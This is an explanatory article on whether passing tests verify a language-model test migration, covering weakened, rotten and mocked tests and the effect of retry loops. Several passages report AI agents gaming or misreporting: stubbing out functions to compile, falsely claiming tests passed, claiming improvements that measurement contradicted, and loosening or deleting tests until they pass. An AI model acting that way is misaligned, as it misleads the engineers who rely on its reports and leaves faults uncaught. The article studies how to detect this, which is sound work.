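# Can a test-suite migration done by a language model be verified from passing tests alone?

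## Tests, test frameworks and what a migration changes

Test migration means rewriting a program's automated tests for a different testing framework without changing the production code, which is the code being tested. Large software projects have thousands of these tests. Engineers used to rewrite them by hand over years or leave them alone, but companies such as Airbnb, Slack and Asana have since used language models to migrate them. A migration is usually considered successful if the new tests pass. How reliable that criterion is depends on what it means for a test to pass and what can count as the same test in a framework that works differently.

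### What an automated test does

An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of the production code and checks the result. *Anatomy of a test*, a page in the documentation of the Python testing framework pytest, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and clean up. Arranging prepares what the action needs, such as objects, database records or credentials for an invented user. The act is a single action that changes something, typically a function call or, in a user interface, a click. The assertion compares the resulting state with the expected one and fails the test if they differ. Cleanup removes what the test left behind so that it does not affect later tests. The page treats the act and the assertion as the test itself and the arrangement as context. A rewritten test with the same name, setup and action is therefore still a different test if its assertion has changed.

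A project's tests form its test suite, and a program called a test runner runs them and reports the results. The reference for *unittest*, Python's built-in test framework, distinguishes a failure, where an assertion does not hold, from an error, where something else goes wrong, such as a crash during setup. In everyday speech, both are called failures. A skipped test does not run, either because someone has marked it to be skipped or because a condition is not met (a Windows-only test on a Linux machine, for example). Skipped tests do not prevent a run from passing. In a sample run in the reference, all four tests are skipped, including one that contains only a command to fail, and the runner's last line is "OK (skipped=4)". A passing run, or green run, is one in which no executed test fails.

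### Why teams change frameworks

Teams often change test frameworks for reasons that have little to do with what any particular test checks. Python projects move from unittest to Pytest for its simpler assertions and reusable setup code, according to *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (Alves, Montandon and Hora, 2026). Web developers have faced more pressure to change. Many web interfaces use React, a JavaScript library for building pages out of components. A component takes inputs (props), may keep its own private data (state), and produces part of the page. According to HubSpot's account of its own migration, Airbnb built the testing framework Enzyme in 2015, and for years it was the standard way to test React components.

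Enzyme needs an adapter for each major version of React, and the adapters stopped at React 17. Wojciech Maj, who had published the unofficial React 17 adapter, wrote in *Enzyme is dead. Now what?* that he tried the React 18 beta and found that a new adapter would require a huge rework of Enzyme itself. A company that wanted React 18 therefore had to stop using Enzyme, and Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* gives this as the main reason for the company's migration. Most companies that left Enzyme moved to React Testing Library (RTL), released in 2018. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) also criticizes Enzyme for encouraging engineers to tie tests to the inner workings of a component instead of to what users see and do.

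### What Enzyme and React Testing Library give access to

An Enzyme test has direct access to the component it tests. Enzyme's *Shallow Rendering API* lists methods including `state()` and `setState()`, which read and overwrite a component's private data; `instance()`, which returns the component object so that the test can call its methods directly; and `props()`, which reads the inputs of any element in the tree. Enzyme can also render a component "shallowly", without rendering the components inside it, so that a fault in a child component does not affect the parent's test.

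RTL has none of this. It renders the component together with its children, and the test looks for elements in the resulting page much as a user would, by their text or role (button, heading, form). Testing Library's official guide, *Migrate from Enzyme*, warns that the two libraries' features do not map one to one. Some calls have near equivalents, as the table shows. Its right-hand column draws on that guide and on Elastic's *Enzyme to React Testing Library Migration*, an instruction file for AI agents.

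| Enzyme call | What it does | Nearest form in RTL |
|---|---|---|
| `find('p').text()` | reads the text of an element chosen by its tag | look for the text on the page |
| `simulate('click')` | simulates a click on an element | click the element on the page |
| `setProps({...})` | changes the component's inputs | render again with new inputs |
| `find(Child).prop('x')` | reads an input passed to a child component | replace the child with a stand-in and inspect its calls |
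| `instance().remove()` | calls a method directly | none; do what a user would do to trigger it |
| `state('count')` | reads private data | none; check what the page shows |

Even the easy rows need information that the old test does not contain. In *Building an AI agent application to migrate a tech stack* (2024), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks migrated one small test by hand. The old test found an element by its `div` tag. RTL has no query for tags, so the new test failed until the technologist added an identifying label to the component, a harmless change to the production code. Slack's engineers met the same obstacle on a larger scale when they first tried a rule-based rewrite, a program that applies fixed transformations to the text of a test file. The right RTL query depends on which roles and labels the component has once it is on the page, and the test file does not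 contain them. Slack's tests also used 65 different Enzyme methods, and the most common, `find`, accepts several kinds of argument. The rules converted 45% of the code in Slack's evaluation files.

The move from unittest to Pytest is a much closer match. Alves and Hora (2026), in *TestMigrationsInPy*, collected 923 such migrations that developers had done by hand, and in many of them one line replaces one line:

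```python
self.assertEqual('/my-dash-app/', req)   # unittest
assert req == "/my-dash-app/"            # Pytest
```

Setup code is harder to migrate. In unittest, a class's `setUp` method runs before every test in the class. The Pytest counterpart, a fixture, normally runs only for the tests that list it by name. In one of the collected examples, the setup clears certain environment variables. If a translator forgot to list the new fixture in one test, that test would run with whatever values were already set, and might well pass. However, Pytest can run unittest tests unmodified, so a project can keep its old tests beside the new ones indefinitely. Enzyme tests, by contrast, run only on the React versions for which an adapter exists.

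A language model migrates a test by reading the old test and the component's source code, then writing a new test. A program runs the new test and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. Covey-Brandt describes this as a retry loop in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*.

### A shopping cart and three tests

Suppose a shop's website has a cart component that shows "3 items". When the user presses Remove, the component must show "2 items" and call a function, `onChange`, with the value 2 to report the new number to the rest of the program. A function that one piece of code passes to another to be called in this way is a callback.

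```jsx
class Cart extends React.Component {
  state = { count: this.props.initialCount };

  remove = () => {
    const count = this.state.count - 1;
    this.setState({ count });
    this.props.onChange(count);
  };

  render() {
    return (
      <div data-testid="cart">
        <p>{this.state.count} items</p>
        <button onClick={this.remove}>Remove</button>
      </div>
    );
  }
}
```

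The old Enzyme test renders the cart, presses the button and checks both results. It uses `jest.fn()` to create a mock, which stands in for a real part of the program and records how the component calls it.

```jsx
test('Remove takes one item out', () => {
  const onChange = jest.fn();
  const wrapper = mount(<Cart initialCount={3} onChange={onChange} />);
  expect(wrapper.find('p').text()).toBe('3 items');

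  wrapper.find('button').simulate('click');

  expect(wrapper.find('p').text()).toBe('2 items');
  expect(onChange).toHaveBeenCalledWith(2);
});
```

A faithful RTL version has the same three assertions in different words:

```jsx
test('Remove takes one item out', async () => {
  const onChange = jest.fn();
  const user = userEvent.setup();
  render(<Cart initialCount={3} onChange={onChange} />);
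  expect(screen.getByText('3 items')).toBeInTheDocument();

  await user.click(screen.getByRole('button', { name: 'Remove' }));

  expect(screen.getByText('2 items')).toBeInTheDocument();
  expect(onChange).toHaveBeenCalledWith(2);
});
```

Here is another RTL version, with the same name and the same click:

```jsx
test('Remove takes one item out', async () => {
  const user = userEvent.setup();
  render(<Cart initialCount={3} onChange={jest.fn()} />);

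  await user.click(screen.getByRole('button', { name: 'Remove' }));

  expect(screen.getByTestId('cart')).toBeInTheDocument();
});
```

All three tests pass. The last one checks only that the cart is still on the page after the click. It would fail if the Remove button were missing or the component crashed while rendering, but it would still pass if Remove took out two items, the number on the page never changed, or the callback never ran.

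### Three readings of "intent preserved"

Covey-Brandt writes that Airbnb set out to preserve "the intent of the original tests and their code coverage". Code coverage is the share of the production code's lines or branches that run during the tests, and a tool can measure it. A test's intent is what it was meant to guard against. This is harder to define precisely, and people who say a migration preserved it may mean any of three things.

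A migrated test can match the old one in three senses. In the narrowest sense, it makes the same assertions, translated. In the second, it fails on the same faulty versions of the production code. The set of faulty versions on which a suite fails is its detection set. In the third, it checks the same user-visible requirement, here that pressing Remove takes one item out of the cart and reports the new number.

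The three readings give mostly the same result for the cart. The faithful version comes close to satisfying all of them, and the version that only looks for the cart satisfies none. The faithful version isn't an exact match because the Enzyme test finds its button by tag and the RTL test finds it by label. If someone changed the label to "Delete" by mistake, only the RTL test would fail. We can't expect detection sets to match exactly across these two frameworks, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

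The readings come apart when the old test checks a component's internals. Enzyme allows this test of the same cart:

```jsx
test('remove() lowers the count', () => {
  const wrapper = mount(<Cart initialCount={3} onChange={jest.fn()} />);
  wrapper.instance().remove();
  expect(wrapper.state('count')).toBe(2);
});
```

It presses no button and reads nothing from the page. Compare it with the faithful RTL test under three changes to the production code:

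| Change to the cart | Internal-state test | Faithful RTL test | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count` gets a new name throughout | fails | passes | nothing |
| The button loses its click handler | passes | fails | Remove does nothing |
| `remove` subtracts 2 | fails | fails | the wrong number |

Kent C. Dodds, who created RTL, based his case against such tests on the first two rows. In *What does "Testing Implementation Details" even mean?* (2018), he wrote two Enzyme tests for an accordion component, a list in which clicking a title opens the text below it. Renaming a state variable broke one of the tests, although the accordion still worked. A careless cleanup of the click handler then broke the accordion for users, but both tests passed.

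Suppose a model replaces the internal-state test with the faithful RTL test. Under the assertion reading, intent is lost because RTL cannot read `count`. Under the fault reading, the new test still catches the wrong subtraction and also catches the missing click handler, so the detection set has grown. The requirement reading gives no clear answer, because the old test never checked the requirement its author presumably cared about. The author may have wanted a working Remove button and tested the method because Enzyme made that easy, or may have cared about the method itself, and the code doesn't show which.

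The fault reading and the requirement reading can also conflict. If the cart also had a method for emptying it that no button called yet, an Enzyme test could call that method directly and catch a fault in it, but a test that works through the page could not reach it. Dropping the Enzyme test would shrink the detection set without exposing users to a fault. The Ant Design project, which develops a library of ready-made React components, made a similar judgement in its own migration. It dropped several tests of functions that real code would never trigger individually, and reported that its coverage did not change.

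Teams differ on whether to port tests 1:1. Elastic instructs agents to do so, keeping the test logic and mocks, but to delete tests that check elements which never reach the page and leave a comment saying why. HubSpot did not want a 1:1 migration, and judged that tens of thousands of its old tests did not apply under RTL's approach. A 1:1 port can still miss failures that the old tests caught. Where an old test read an input passed to a child component, Elastic's recipe replaces the child with a mock and checks how the parent calls it. This keeps the assertion, but if the old test rendered the real child, a crash inside that child no longer fails the test.

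A "weakened test", a term that combines the last two readings, is a migrated test that passes but no longer catches some fault that its original caught and that it should still catch. Running both tests against the same faulty code with a tool can help show whether the migrated test misses a fault that the original caught. Whether it should still catch that fault is a judgement about what the program should do for its users, and two competent engineers could disagree about the internal-state test above.

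## What a passing run shows and what it leaves open

### One version and many

A test suite works like a function that takes a version of the production code and returns pass or fail. Running the suite once gives the result for one version. At the end of a test migration, that version is the current code, and the result is a pass.

Whether the migration preserved the old suite is a question about other versions. Suppose someone breaks the shopping cart next month. If the old suite would have failed on the broken cart, the new suite should fail on it too, unless the team has decided that it no longer needs to catch that fault. Let D(old) and D(new) be the detection sets of the two suites, and let X be the faults that the team has chosen to give up. Preservation then means:

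D(old) \ X ⊆ D(new)

In words, every fault in the old detection set, except those in X, is also in the new one, D(new). A passing run on the present code doesn't show that D(new) contains any faults.

A suite with no tests would pass on the present code and on every other version, so it would catch nothing. Some test runners report an error when they find no tests, but adding one test with an empty body avoids that error. Since a suite that catches nothing can pass, a passing run can't establish that the new suite catches what the old one caught.

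The table gives the output of four tests on six versions of the cart.

| Version of the cart | Old Enzyme test | Faithful RTL test | RTL test that only looks for the cart | Test with an empty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present code | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Remove takes out two items | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| The number on the page never changes | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| The callback never runs | fail | fail | pass | pass |
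| The Remove button is missing | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| The button's label is "Delete" by mistake | pass | fail | fail | pass |

A passing run covers only the first row, where all four tests agree. In the last row, the RTL test that only looks for the cart catches a fault that the Enzyme test misses, so a migrated test can catch a new fault and still be weakened. Comparing the sizes of the two detection sets wouldn't show whether a test was weakened, because preservation depends on which faults are in them. A weakened test may do no harm to the whole suite if another test fails on the same faulty version.

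### When the tests stay the same

A passing run is much stronger evidence when a language model rewrites production code instead of tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. He checked that the tests were actually running and merged the new code once the whole suite passed on all six platforms. The run on one of them, a Linux system, executed 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million assertions.

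When Bun was rewritten in Rust, the program changed and the test suite stayed the same. The suite could already fail on broken versions of Bun, so the pass showed that the Rust version had none of the faults the suite could detect. An empty program would have failed almost at once. A test migration changes the suite instead of the program, and a suite with no tests in it would pass.

During the port, Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs, which are placeholders that do no work. Sumner changed the instructions and the stubs stopped appearing. Even without that change, the test suite would have been run later, and a stub fails any test that needs the real function. A migration of the tests themselves has no second check like this unless the team adds one.

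Even an unchanged test suite catches only the bugs its tests can detect. The Rust version of Bun passed every test but still had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which the team later fixed. One came from an assertion that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. In Zig, the code inside the assertion always runs. The Rust translation used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, which also removed a function call that the development server needed. Debug builds worked, but in release builds some projects could no longer update a page properly while a developer was editing it.

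Parsai, Murgia and colleagues (2015), in *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring*, described the same asymmetry before language models wrote tests. Tests can show that reorganizing production code has changed its behavior, but nothing provides the same check when developers reorganize the tests. Parsai and colleagues split one test of salary calculations into three and planted a copying mistake, so that the check on a manager's pay required at least 1,500 instead of 2,500. All the tests passed before and after the change, and both times they executed every line and branch of the production code. But on a faulty version of that code, which subtracted a manager's extra pay instead of adding it, the old test failed and the new ones passed. The example is simplified, but it shows that a passing run can miss an ordinary copying mistake.

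### What a pass rules out

A passing run still rules out a good deal. Many mistakes in a new test stop it from passing on correct code: it may import a file that doesn't exist, look for an element that isn't on the page, or lack part of its setup. Alves and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, migrate 40 Python tests from unittest to Pytest. They used 12 combinations of model, prompt and sampling setting, which produced 480 migrated versions, and ran each one in its original project. Of these, 247 failed. The failures break down as follows:

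- 156 were type errors in a single project, mostly because the models had replaced shared setup code with objects that they created directly
- 37 were syntax errors
- 42 had lost a fixture, changed a function's parameters or broken the structure that the project's other tests relied on
- 12 were assertions that ran and turned out false, all in versions of one test where rounding differed.

So running the tests mostly caught versions that didn't work as tests at all. Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably fail less often, but a run catches these errors regardless of their source. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that a migrated test can pass and still no longer check what the original was meant to check.

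A pass also means that the new suite raises no false alarms on the current code, at least in that run. This is useful because developers must investigate every failure and soon stop trusting a suite that fails for no reason. But this assumes that the current code is correct. If the cart has a bug that the old test missed, a model that adjusts the new test until it passes may record the bug as expected behavior.

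How much more a pass shows depends on what the test asserts. The faithful RTL test passes only if it finds "3 items" before the click and "2 items" after it. For that to happen, the component must have rendered, the test must have found the right button, the click must have reached the handler, and the number must have gone down by exactly one. A wrong setup would probably have made one of these steps fail, so the pass is good evidence that the test exercises the behavior in its name. A reader can also work out part of the test's detection set from the assertion, because the test will fail on any version that shows a different number after the click.

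A test that only asserts that the cart is still on the page would pass after a click on almost anything, or after no click. The runner would still print that "Remove takes one item out" passed, the same line it prints for a test that checks that one item was removed. Someone has to read the test to know which kind of pass it is, because a run gives the result on only one version of the code, while the test's text determines the result on every version.

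Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes submitting something worthless as an easy way to find out how much an acceptance check establishes. While auditing a benchmark for coding agents, Jarmak entered an "agent" that only repeated each instruction back. Some of the automatic graders gave it credit, and one gave it full marks because that grader searched for words already in the instruction. The equivalent for a test migration is a file of correctly named tests with empty bodies, which would be accepted if the only requirement were that the tests pass.

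### A statement that tests pass and a log of the run

The argument so far assumes that a run took place. Often the first evidence of this is a statement from the agent that did the work, a language model that can edit files and run commands. In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, Holloran (2026) describes five months of running such agents on several projects. Two agents made the same change on the same day, and both reported that the tests passed. Both changes failed within minutes on the continuous integration (CI) server, a shared machine that runs the tests on every proposed change. When Holloran asked how it had checked, one agent replied that it had read only the end of the output.

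Holloran now requires agents to paste the runner's summary line, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)", and compares it with the CI log. An agent could still make the line up, but Holloran thinks the false reports were careless summaries rather than deception, and that an agent which has to copy the line must at least find the end of the run. Jarmak cites more systematic evidence of false reports from an experiment by Park and Choi, in which an agent claimed an improvement after each of 54 rounds of work, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative.

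A log is better evidence than a statement, but it still has to be checked. A test runner can return a success code even when it finds no tests, so Jarmak recommends comparing the number of tests that ran with the number expected. Jarmak also treats every edit as creating a new candidate, so the earlier result no longer applies. In a migration, a log from before the last round of edits therefore doesn't show that the merged tests passed.

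The result also depends on the machine. In one of Holloran's projects, all 3,933 tests passed locally, but one failed twice on the CI server. The server used a newer version of Node, the program that runs the tests, and was fast enough to expose a timing error in a cookie's expiry. Strictly, then, the function's input is a version of the code together with the environment it runs in. A complete log records both and shows that the suite passed for that one input.

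### What retry loops do to the odds

A retry loop stops at the first attempt that passes, so passing determines which of the model's attempts the team keeps. The calculation below illustrates the effect with invented rates, and assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chances.

If each attempt at a hard file has a 2% chance of a faithful pass, a 2% chance of a weakened pass and a 96% chance of failure, the chance of a pass within 10 attempts is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Within 100 attempts it is about 98%. However many attempts it takes, the pass is as likely to be weakened as faithful.

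Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula while studying how many answers to request from a model when the check on them is imperfect. In the terms used here, let f be the chance of a faithful pass on each attempt and w the chance of a weakened one. The chance of ending with a faithful test within N attempts is:

f / (f + w) × (1 − (1 − f − w)ᴺ)

The right-hand factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction f / (f + w) is the share of passes that are faithful, and extra attempts can't improve it because it doesn't depend on N. The next table compares the hard file with an easy one, for which the chances are 30%, 2% and 68%.

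| File | Attempts allowed | Faithful pass | Weakened pass | No pass | Weakened share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 17% | 17% | 66% | 50% |
| Hard | 100 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% |
| Easy | 10 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Easy | 100 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% | 6% |

Going from 10 to 100 attempts on the hard file produces more faithful tests, but it also nearly triples the chance that a weakened test ends up in the suite. Meanwhile, the visible success rate rises from poor to excellent. A team can estimate f + w from its logs by counting how often an attempt passes, but more runs on the present code won't separate f from w.

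A real suite contains both easy and hard files. With 900 easy files and 100 hard ones, about 914 pass within 10 attempts, and about 8% of those are weakened tests. Within 100 attempts, about 998 pass. Of the roughly 84 files that pass only after the tenth attempt, about 40% are weakened tests. If these rates were roughly right, the number of attempts a file needed would help reviewers decide which tests to read first.

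Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect with programs instead of tests. They had models write short programs, kept the first one that passed a benchmark's limited tests, and then ran it against a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Easy problems dropped out early, leaving hard ones on which a wrong program was more likely to pass. When they assumed that one wrong program did as much harm as four correct ones did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computation.

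The same calculation applies to the two files above if a file that never passes counts as zero. The easy file is worth attempting as long as a weakened test does less than 15 times as much harm as a faithful test does good. The hard file is worth attempting only if a weakened test does less harm than a faithful test does good. The models that Stroebl and colleagues used are well behind current ones, and a better model would turn many hard files into easy ones. That would reduce the problem but not remove the ceiling, which depends only on the ratio of f to w.

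Real attempts aren't independent, and this mostly makes the 98% too optimistic. In the experiment by Alves and colleagues, 72.5% of the migrated versions were exact duplicates of another version, although the prompts and settings differed. In an example from Iyengar, a small model solved mathematics problems on an average of 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within 10 attempts, but the measured rates for each problem gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Some test files are probably like that too, and a hundred attempts at them would mostly fail in the same way.

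### How error messages change the odds

A retry loop returns the errors to the model, so both f and w can change from one attempt to the next. Covey-Brandt reports that Airbnb retried many of its hardest files 50 to 100 times.

Error messages can raise the faithful rate. If the new test looks for a button called "Remove item" and the error message shows that the page has one called "Remove", the model can correct the query and leave the assertions unchanged. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) supports this with 500 real cases, from 15 Java projects, of a code change breaking a test. Models repaired the tests more effectively when given the failure symptoms, the code change and the surrounding code, and repeated rounds of repair helped further. If feedback raised f for the hard file from 2% to 10% and left w at 2%, the weakened share of passes would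 fall from half to about 17%.

Errors can also raise the weakened rate. When an assertion fails, the model can correct the steps before it or change the assertion, and changing the assertion is often easier. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) examined 300 reports from a system that wrote and repaired browser tests for a business application. Seven of the ten groups of tests ended up passing. Many of the repairs were genuine, such as corrected selectors and timeouts, but one group passed only after the system loosened an assertion on the fourth round of repair, and another only after it deleted a test on the seventh. Lee therefore puts the success rate at 70% if all passes count and 50% if those two groups are excluded. Ten groups from one application are too few to estimate a rate for other projects, but they show that the same repair loop can produce both genuine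 fixes and weakened tests. If w for the hard file rose to 6% while f stayed at 2%, three quarters of the passes would be weakened tests.

The harmful kind of feedback may also become more common as a loop goes on. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) found that after models had repeatedly repaired programs they had written, failed assertions made up 79–100% of the remaining failures. The tests stayed fixed during those repairs, whereas in a test migration the model is rewriting the file that contains the assertion. This finding doesn't show how often migrations weaken tests, but it gives a reason to look closely at late passes that doesn't depend on the invented numbers.

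An error message may contain the value that would make the assertion pass. If the test expects "2 items" and the message reports that the page shows "1 items", a model can copy "1 items" into the test. That value may be right, since the old test could have started from a different number, but it may also hide a mistake in the new setup. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies a deliberate version of this, in which a program replaces each wrong expected value in a model's tests with whatever a reference program returns. The repaired values will always match the reference program, so the paper calls it "tautological" to judge the tests by running them on that program again. It instead measures whether the tests accept correct programs and fail on wrong ones, using programs that played no part in the repair.

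## How a migrated test can pass while checking less

Most weakened tests look ordinary because they keep the old test's name and setup and usually contain an assertion. But the assertion never runs, or it accepts results the old one would have rejected. Engineers make the same mistakes when writing tests by hand, but a migration rewrites thousands of tests at once.

### Tests that never run

The rules a test runner uses to find tests differ between frameworks. Pytest collects any class that inherits from unittest's `TestCase`, whatever its name, but by default it collects other classes only if their names begin with "Test".

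```python
class CartTests(unittest.TestCase):   # Pytest runs this test
    def test_remove(self): ...

class CartTests:                      # Pytest ignores this one
    def test_remove(self): ...
```

Removing the inheritance is a normal step in this migration, and Alves and colleagues told the models to do it in one of their prompts. A class called `CartTests` then drops out of the suite without an error. They attribute some of the failures in their experiment to broken test discovery after a model moved test functions out of their classes. They could see this because they looked up the result of each migrated test. In a run of a whole suite, the only sign would be a lower test count.

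Skipped tests are easier to see. In Jest, a common test runner for React projects, `test.skip` skips one test. `test.only`, which developers use while debugging, skips all the other tests in the file.

```jsx
test.only('shows the number of items', () => { /* ... */ });
test('Remove takes one item out', () => { /* never runs */ });
```

Slack prompted the model to convert every test case and keep the same number of tests in the file. This guards against dropped tests, but a skipped test that remains in the file still counts toward the total. Jest prints the number of skipped tests in its summary.

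### Assertions that never run

A test can run to the end without reaching its assertion. Suppose the cart also lists its products, and a test checks that each row says "In stock":

```jsx
screen.queryAllByRole('listitem').forEach((row) => {
  expect(row).toHaveTextContent('In stock');
});
```

If the component doesn't render its rows as list items, the query returns an empty list, the loop body never runs, and the test passes. The related query `getAllByRole` would have thrown an error. This mistake is likely in a migration from Enzyme because the old test found the rows by tag or component name, and the new one has to find them another way.

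An early return has the same effect:

```jsx
const button = screen.queryByRole('button', { name: 'Remove item' });
if (!button) return;
// the click and the assertions follow
```

The button's label is "Remove", so the test stops on the second line.

The third variant involves timing. Enzyme's `simulate` finishes before the next line of the test runs, but an RTL test often has to wait for a click or an update to the page. `waitFor` repeats a check until it passes or time runs out, and the test must wait for it with `await`.

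```jsx
waitFor(() => expect(onChange).toHaveBeenCalledWith(2));   // no await
```

If an asynchronous assertion is missing its `await`, the test function ends before the assertion finishes, and the runner records a pass. A test can also run its assertion and discard the result. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), a study of unit tests written by language models, found some tests that caught the failures raised by their own assertions and ran to the end.

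These mistakes don't change the number of tests, and often don't change the coverage of the production code, but they do show up in the number of assertions that ran. Jest's `expect.hasAssertions()` makes a test fail if it reaches no assertion, which would catch the empty loop and the early return. A linter, which checks source code for suspicious patterns, is better suited to finding a missing `await`.

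### Rotten green tests

Researchers had named this problem before language models wrote many tests. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) defines a rotten green test as one that passes and contains assertions but doesn't execute them. The paper distinguishes it from a smoke test, which has no assertions by design and only checks that the code runs without crashing. Its tool, DrTest, first reads the source code to find tests that contain an assertion, either directly or in a helper function they call. It then runs each test and classifies it as rotten if it passes without executing any assertion.

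Delplanque and colleagues give an example from Pharo, an open-source programming language. A test was meant to check that a collection prints its elements with commas between them. Its author expected a string to fill up as the program wrote to a stream, but the string stayed empty. The only assertion was inside a loop over the parts of that string, so it never ran. Someone reported the problem in February 2013, but the maintainers closed the report without changing anything, and the test was still there at the end of 2017. The researchers consider such a test worse than no test, because a coverage report will list the printing code as executed, and developers won't notice that nothing checks it.

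In that first analysis, DrTest flagged 34 of 14,539 tests in eight parts of Pharo, or about 0.2%. It could flag only tests in which no assertion ran. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) later tracked each place in a test that calls an assertion, and found 294 rotten tests among 19,905 in mature Pharo projects, or about 1.5%. The finer method probably explains part of the increase, though the projects also differed. It still raised some false alarms, for example when a test was meant to reach an assertion only under certain conditions.

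In *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*, Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues (2021) extended the search to about a hundred mature projects in each language. They found similar kinds of rotten tests in all three, and in Pharo and Python they also found production bugs that rotten tests had hidden.

People wrote these tests and maintained them for years, so an old suite of 15,000 tests might contain a couple of hundred rotten ones if the 2019 rate applied. A faithful translation of a rotten test is also rotten, but the migration hasn't weakened it, because the original caught nothing that the translation misses. Running the same detector on the old suite first would separate the inherited rotten tests from the new ones.

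### Looser assertions

An assertion can run every time and accept too much. In the cart test, a small change is enough:

```jsx
expect(onChange).toHaveBeenCalledWith(2);   // old
expect(onChange).toHaveBeenCalled();        // new
```

The new line passes if the cart reports 2, 1 or 500 items.

Slack's published prompt contains a rule that loosens assertions systematically. It told the model: "Ensure all texts/strings are converted to lowercase regex expression." A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of texts. Slack's example was `screen.getByText(/your text here/i)`, where the `i` means that capitals don't matter. Under this rule, the faithful assertion from the cart test changes as follows:

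```jsx
expect(screen.getByText('2 items')).toBeInTheDocument();    // string
expect(screen.getByText(/2 items/i)).toBeInTheDocument();   // pattern
```

The difference in capitals is a smaller change than the difference in how much of the text must match. RTL compares a string with an element's whole text, ignoring only extra spaces, but it looks for a pattern anywhere in that text.

| Text on the page | `'2 items'` | `/2 items/i` |
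|---|---|---|
| 2 items | pass | pass |
| 2 ITEMS | fail | pass |
| 12 items | fail | pass |
| -2 items | fail | pass |
| 2 items could not be removed | fail | pass |
| 3 items | fail | fail |

The old Enzyme assertion, `expect(wrapper.find('p').text()).toBe('2 items')`, would have failed on every row but the first. The pattern accepts a wrong number, a negative number and an error message. An unescaped full stop can make a pattern even looser because it matches any character, so `/total: 2.50/i` accepts "Total: 2950".

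Patterns can be reasonable when a test uses a text only to find something. If the test has to press a button, `{ name: /remove/i }` avoids a false alarm when a designer changes "Remove" to "REMOVE". It would also accept "Remove all", but pressing the wrong button will often make a later assertion fail. The rule does more harm where the text is itself the result under test, as with the number of items. Slack's rule covered "all texts/strings", so it applied to both uses. The pattern `/^2 items$/i`, which must match the whole text, would have ignored capitalization and still rejected all the other wrong outputs in the table.

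A looser pattern can also make a test stricter. `getByText` raises an error if it finds more than one match, so `getByText(/item/i)` fails on a page that shows both "3 items" and "Add an item". A retry loop would then lead the model to use a more specific pattern, so the rule doesn't weaken every test. Slack's developers also checked the generated code before merging it. The prompt shows which wrong outputs the converted assertions could accept, but not how many such assertions ended up in Slack's suite.

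Loosening assertions can leave the number of tests, the number of assertions and the coverage unchanged. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* proposes changing only the value that an assertion is supposed to verify, then checking whether the test fails. For the cart, this would mean making the component output 3 instead of 2. This method avoids crediting a test that fails for an unrelated reason, such as a crash in the faulty code.

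### Mocks in place of the tested code

Suppose the cart calls a function, `total`, to add up its prices, and the old test rendered the cart with two products at $10 each. The migrated test might contain this:

```jsx
jest.mock('./pricing', () => ({ total: () => 20 }));

expect(screen.getByText('Total: $20')).toBeInTheDocument();
```

The first line replaces the real `total` function with one that always returns 20. The assertion is as exact as the old one, but it now checks only that the cart displays the number it receives. If someone breaks the real `total`, this test will still pass.

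A model migrating tests from Enzyme has some good reasons to add mocks. RTL renders the child components that a shallow Enzyme test left out, and these may need a server, a data store or a browser feature that the test environment lacks. A mock is the quickest way to get past the resulting error. For one common case, a missing data store, Slack's prompt instead told the model to wrap each component in a provider with a test version of the store, so that the component's own code could still run.

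A mock can weaken a migrated test if it replaces code that the old test ran. Mocking a network request that the old test never made loses nothing, but a test migrated with Elastic's recipe can stop catching faults in a child component. A reviewer can spot the mock by a new `jest.mock` line in the changed file, and sometimes by lower coverage of the replaced code. Coverage won't fall if any other test in the suite still runs that code.

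### Checks that something is absent

Some tests check that a thing doesn't happen, such as an error message after a successful removal. An Enzyme test can look for the message by its CSS class, a label that developers use for styling. The RTL version usually looks for text:

```jsx
expect(wrapper.find('.cart-error').exists()).toBe(false);      // Enzyme
expect(screen.queryByText('Error')).not.toBeInTheDocument();   // RTL
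```

If the message actually reads "Could not remove this item", the new assertion checks that the wrong text is absent, so it passes whether or not the message is on the page. A retry loop therefore never sends the test back to the model. If the test instead expected the message to appear, the same mistake would make it fail, and the model would correct it.

Slack's method of supplying context can't fully solve this. Before each conversion, its program ran the old Enzyme test and saved the page that the component produced, to give the model the real labels and text. But when a test checks that an element is absent, the saved page doesn't include that element's wording, so the model has to find it in the component's source code or another test, or guess it.

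Parentheses have a special meaning in a regular expression, so each one in the text to be matched needs a backslash in front of it.

```jsx
expect(screen.queryByText(/cart (2)/i)).not.toBeInTheDocument();
```

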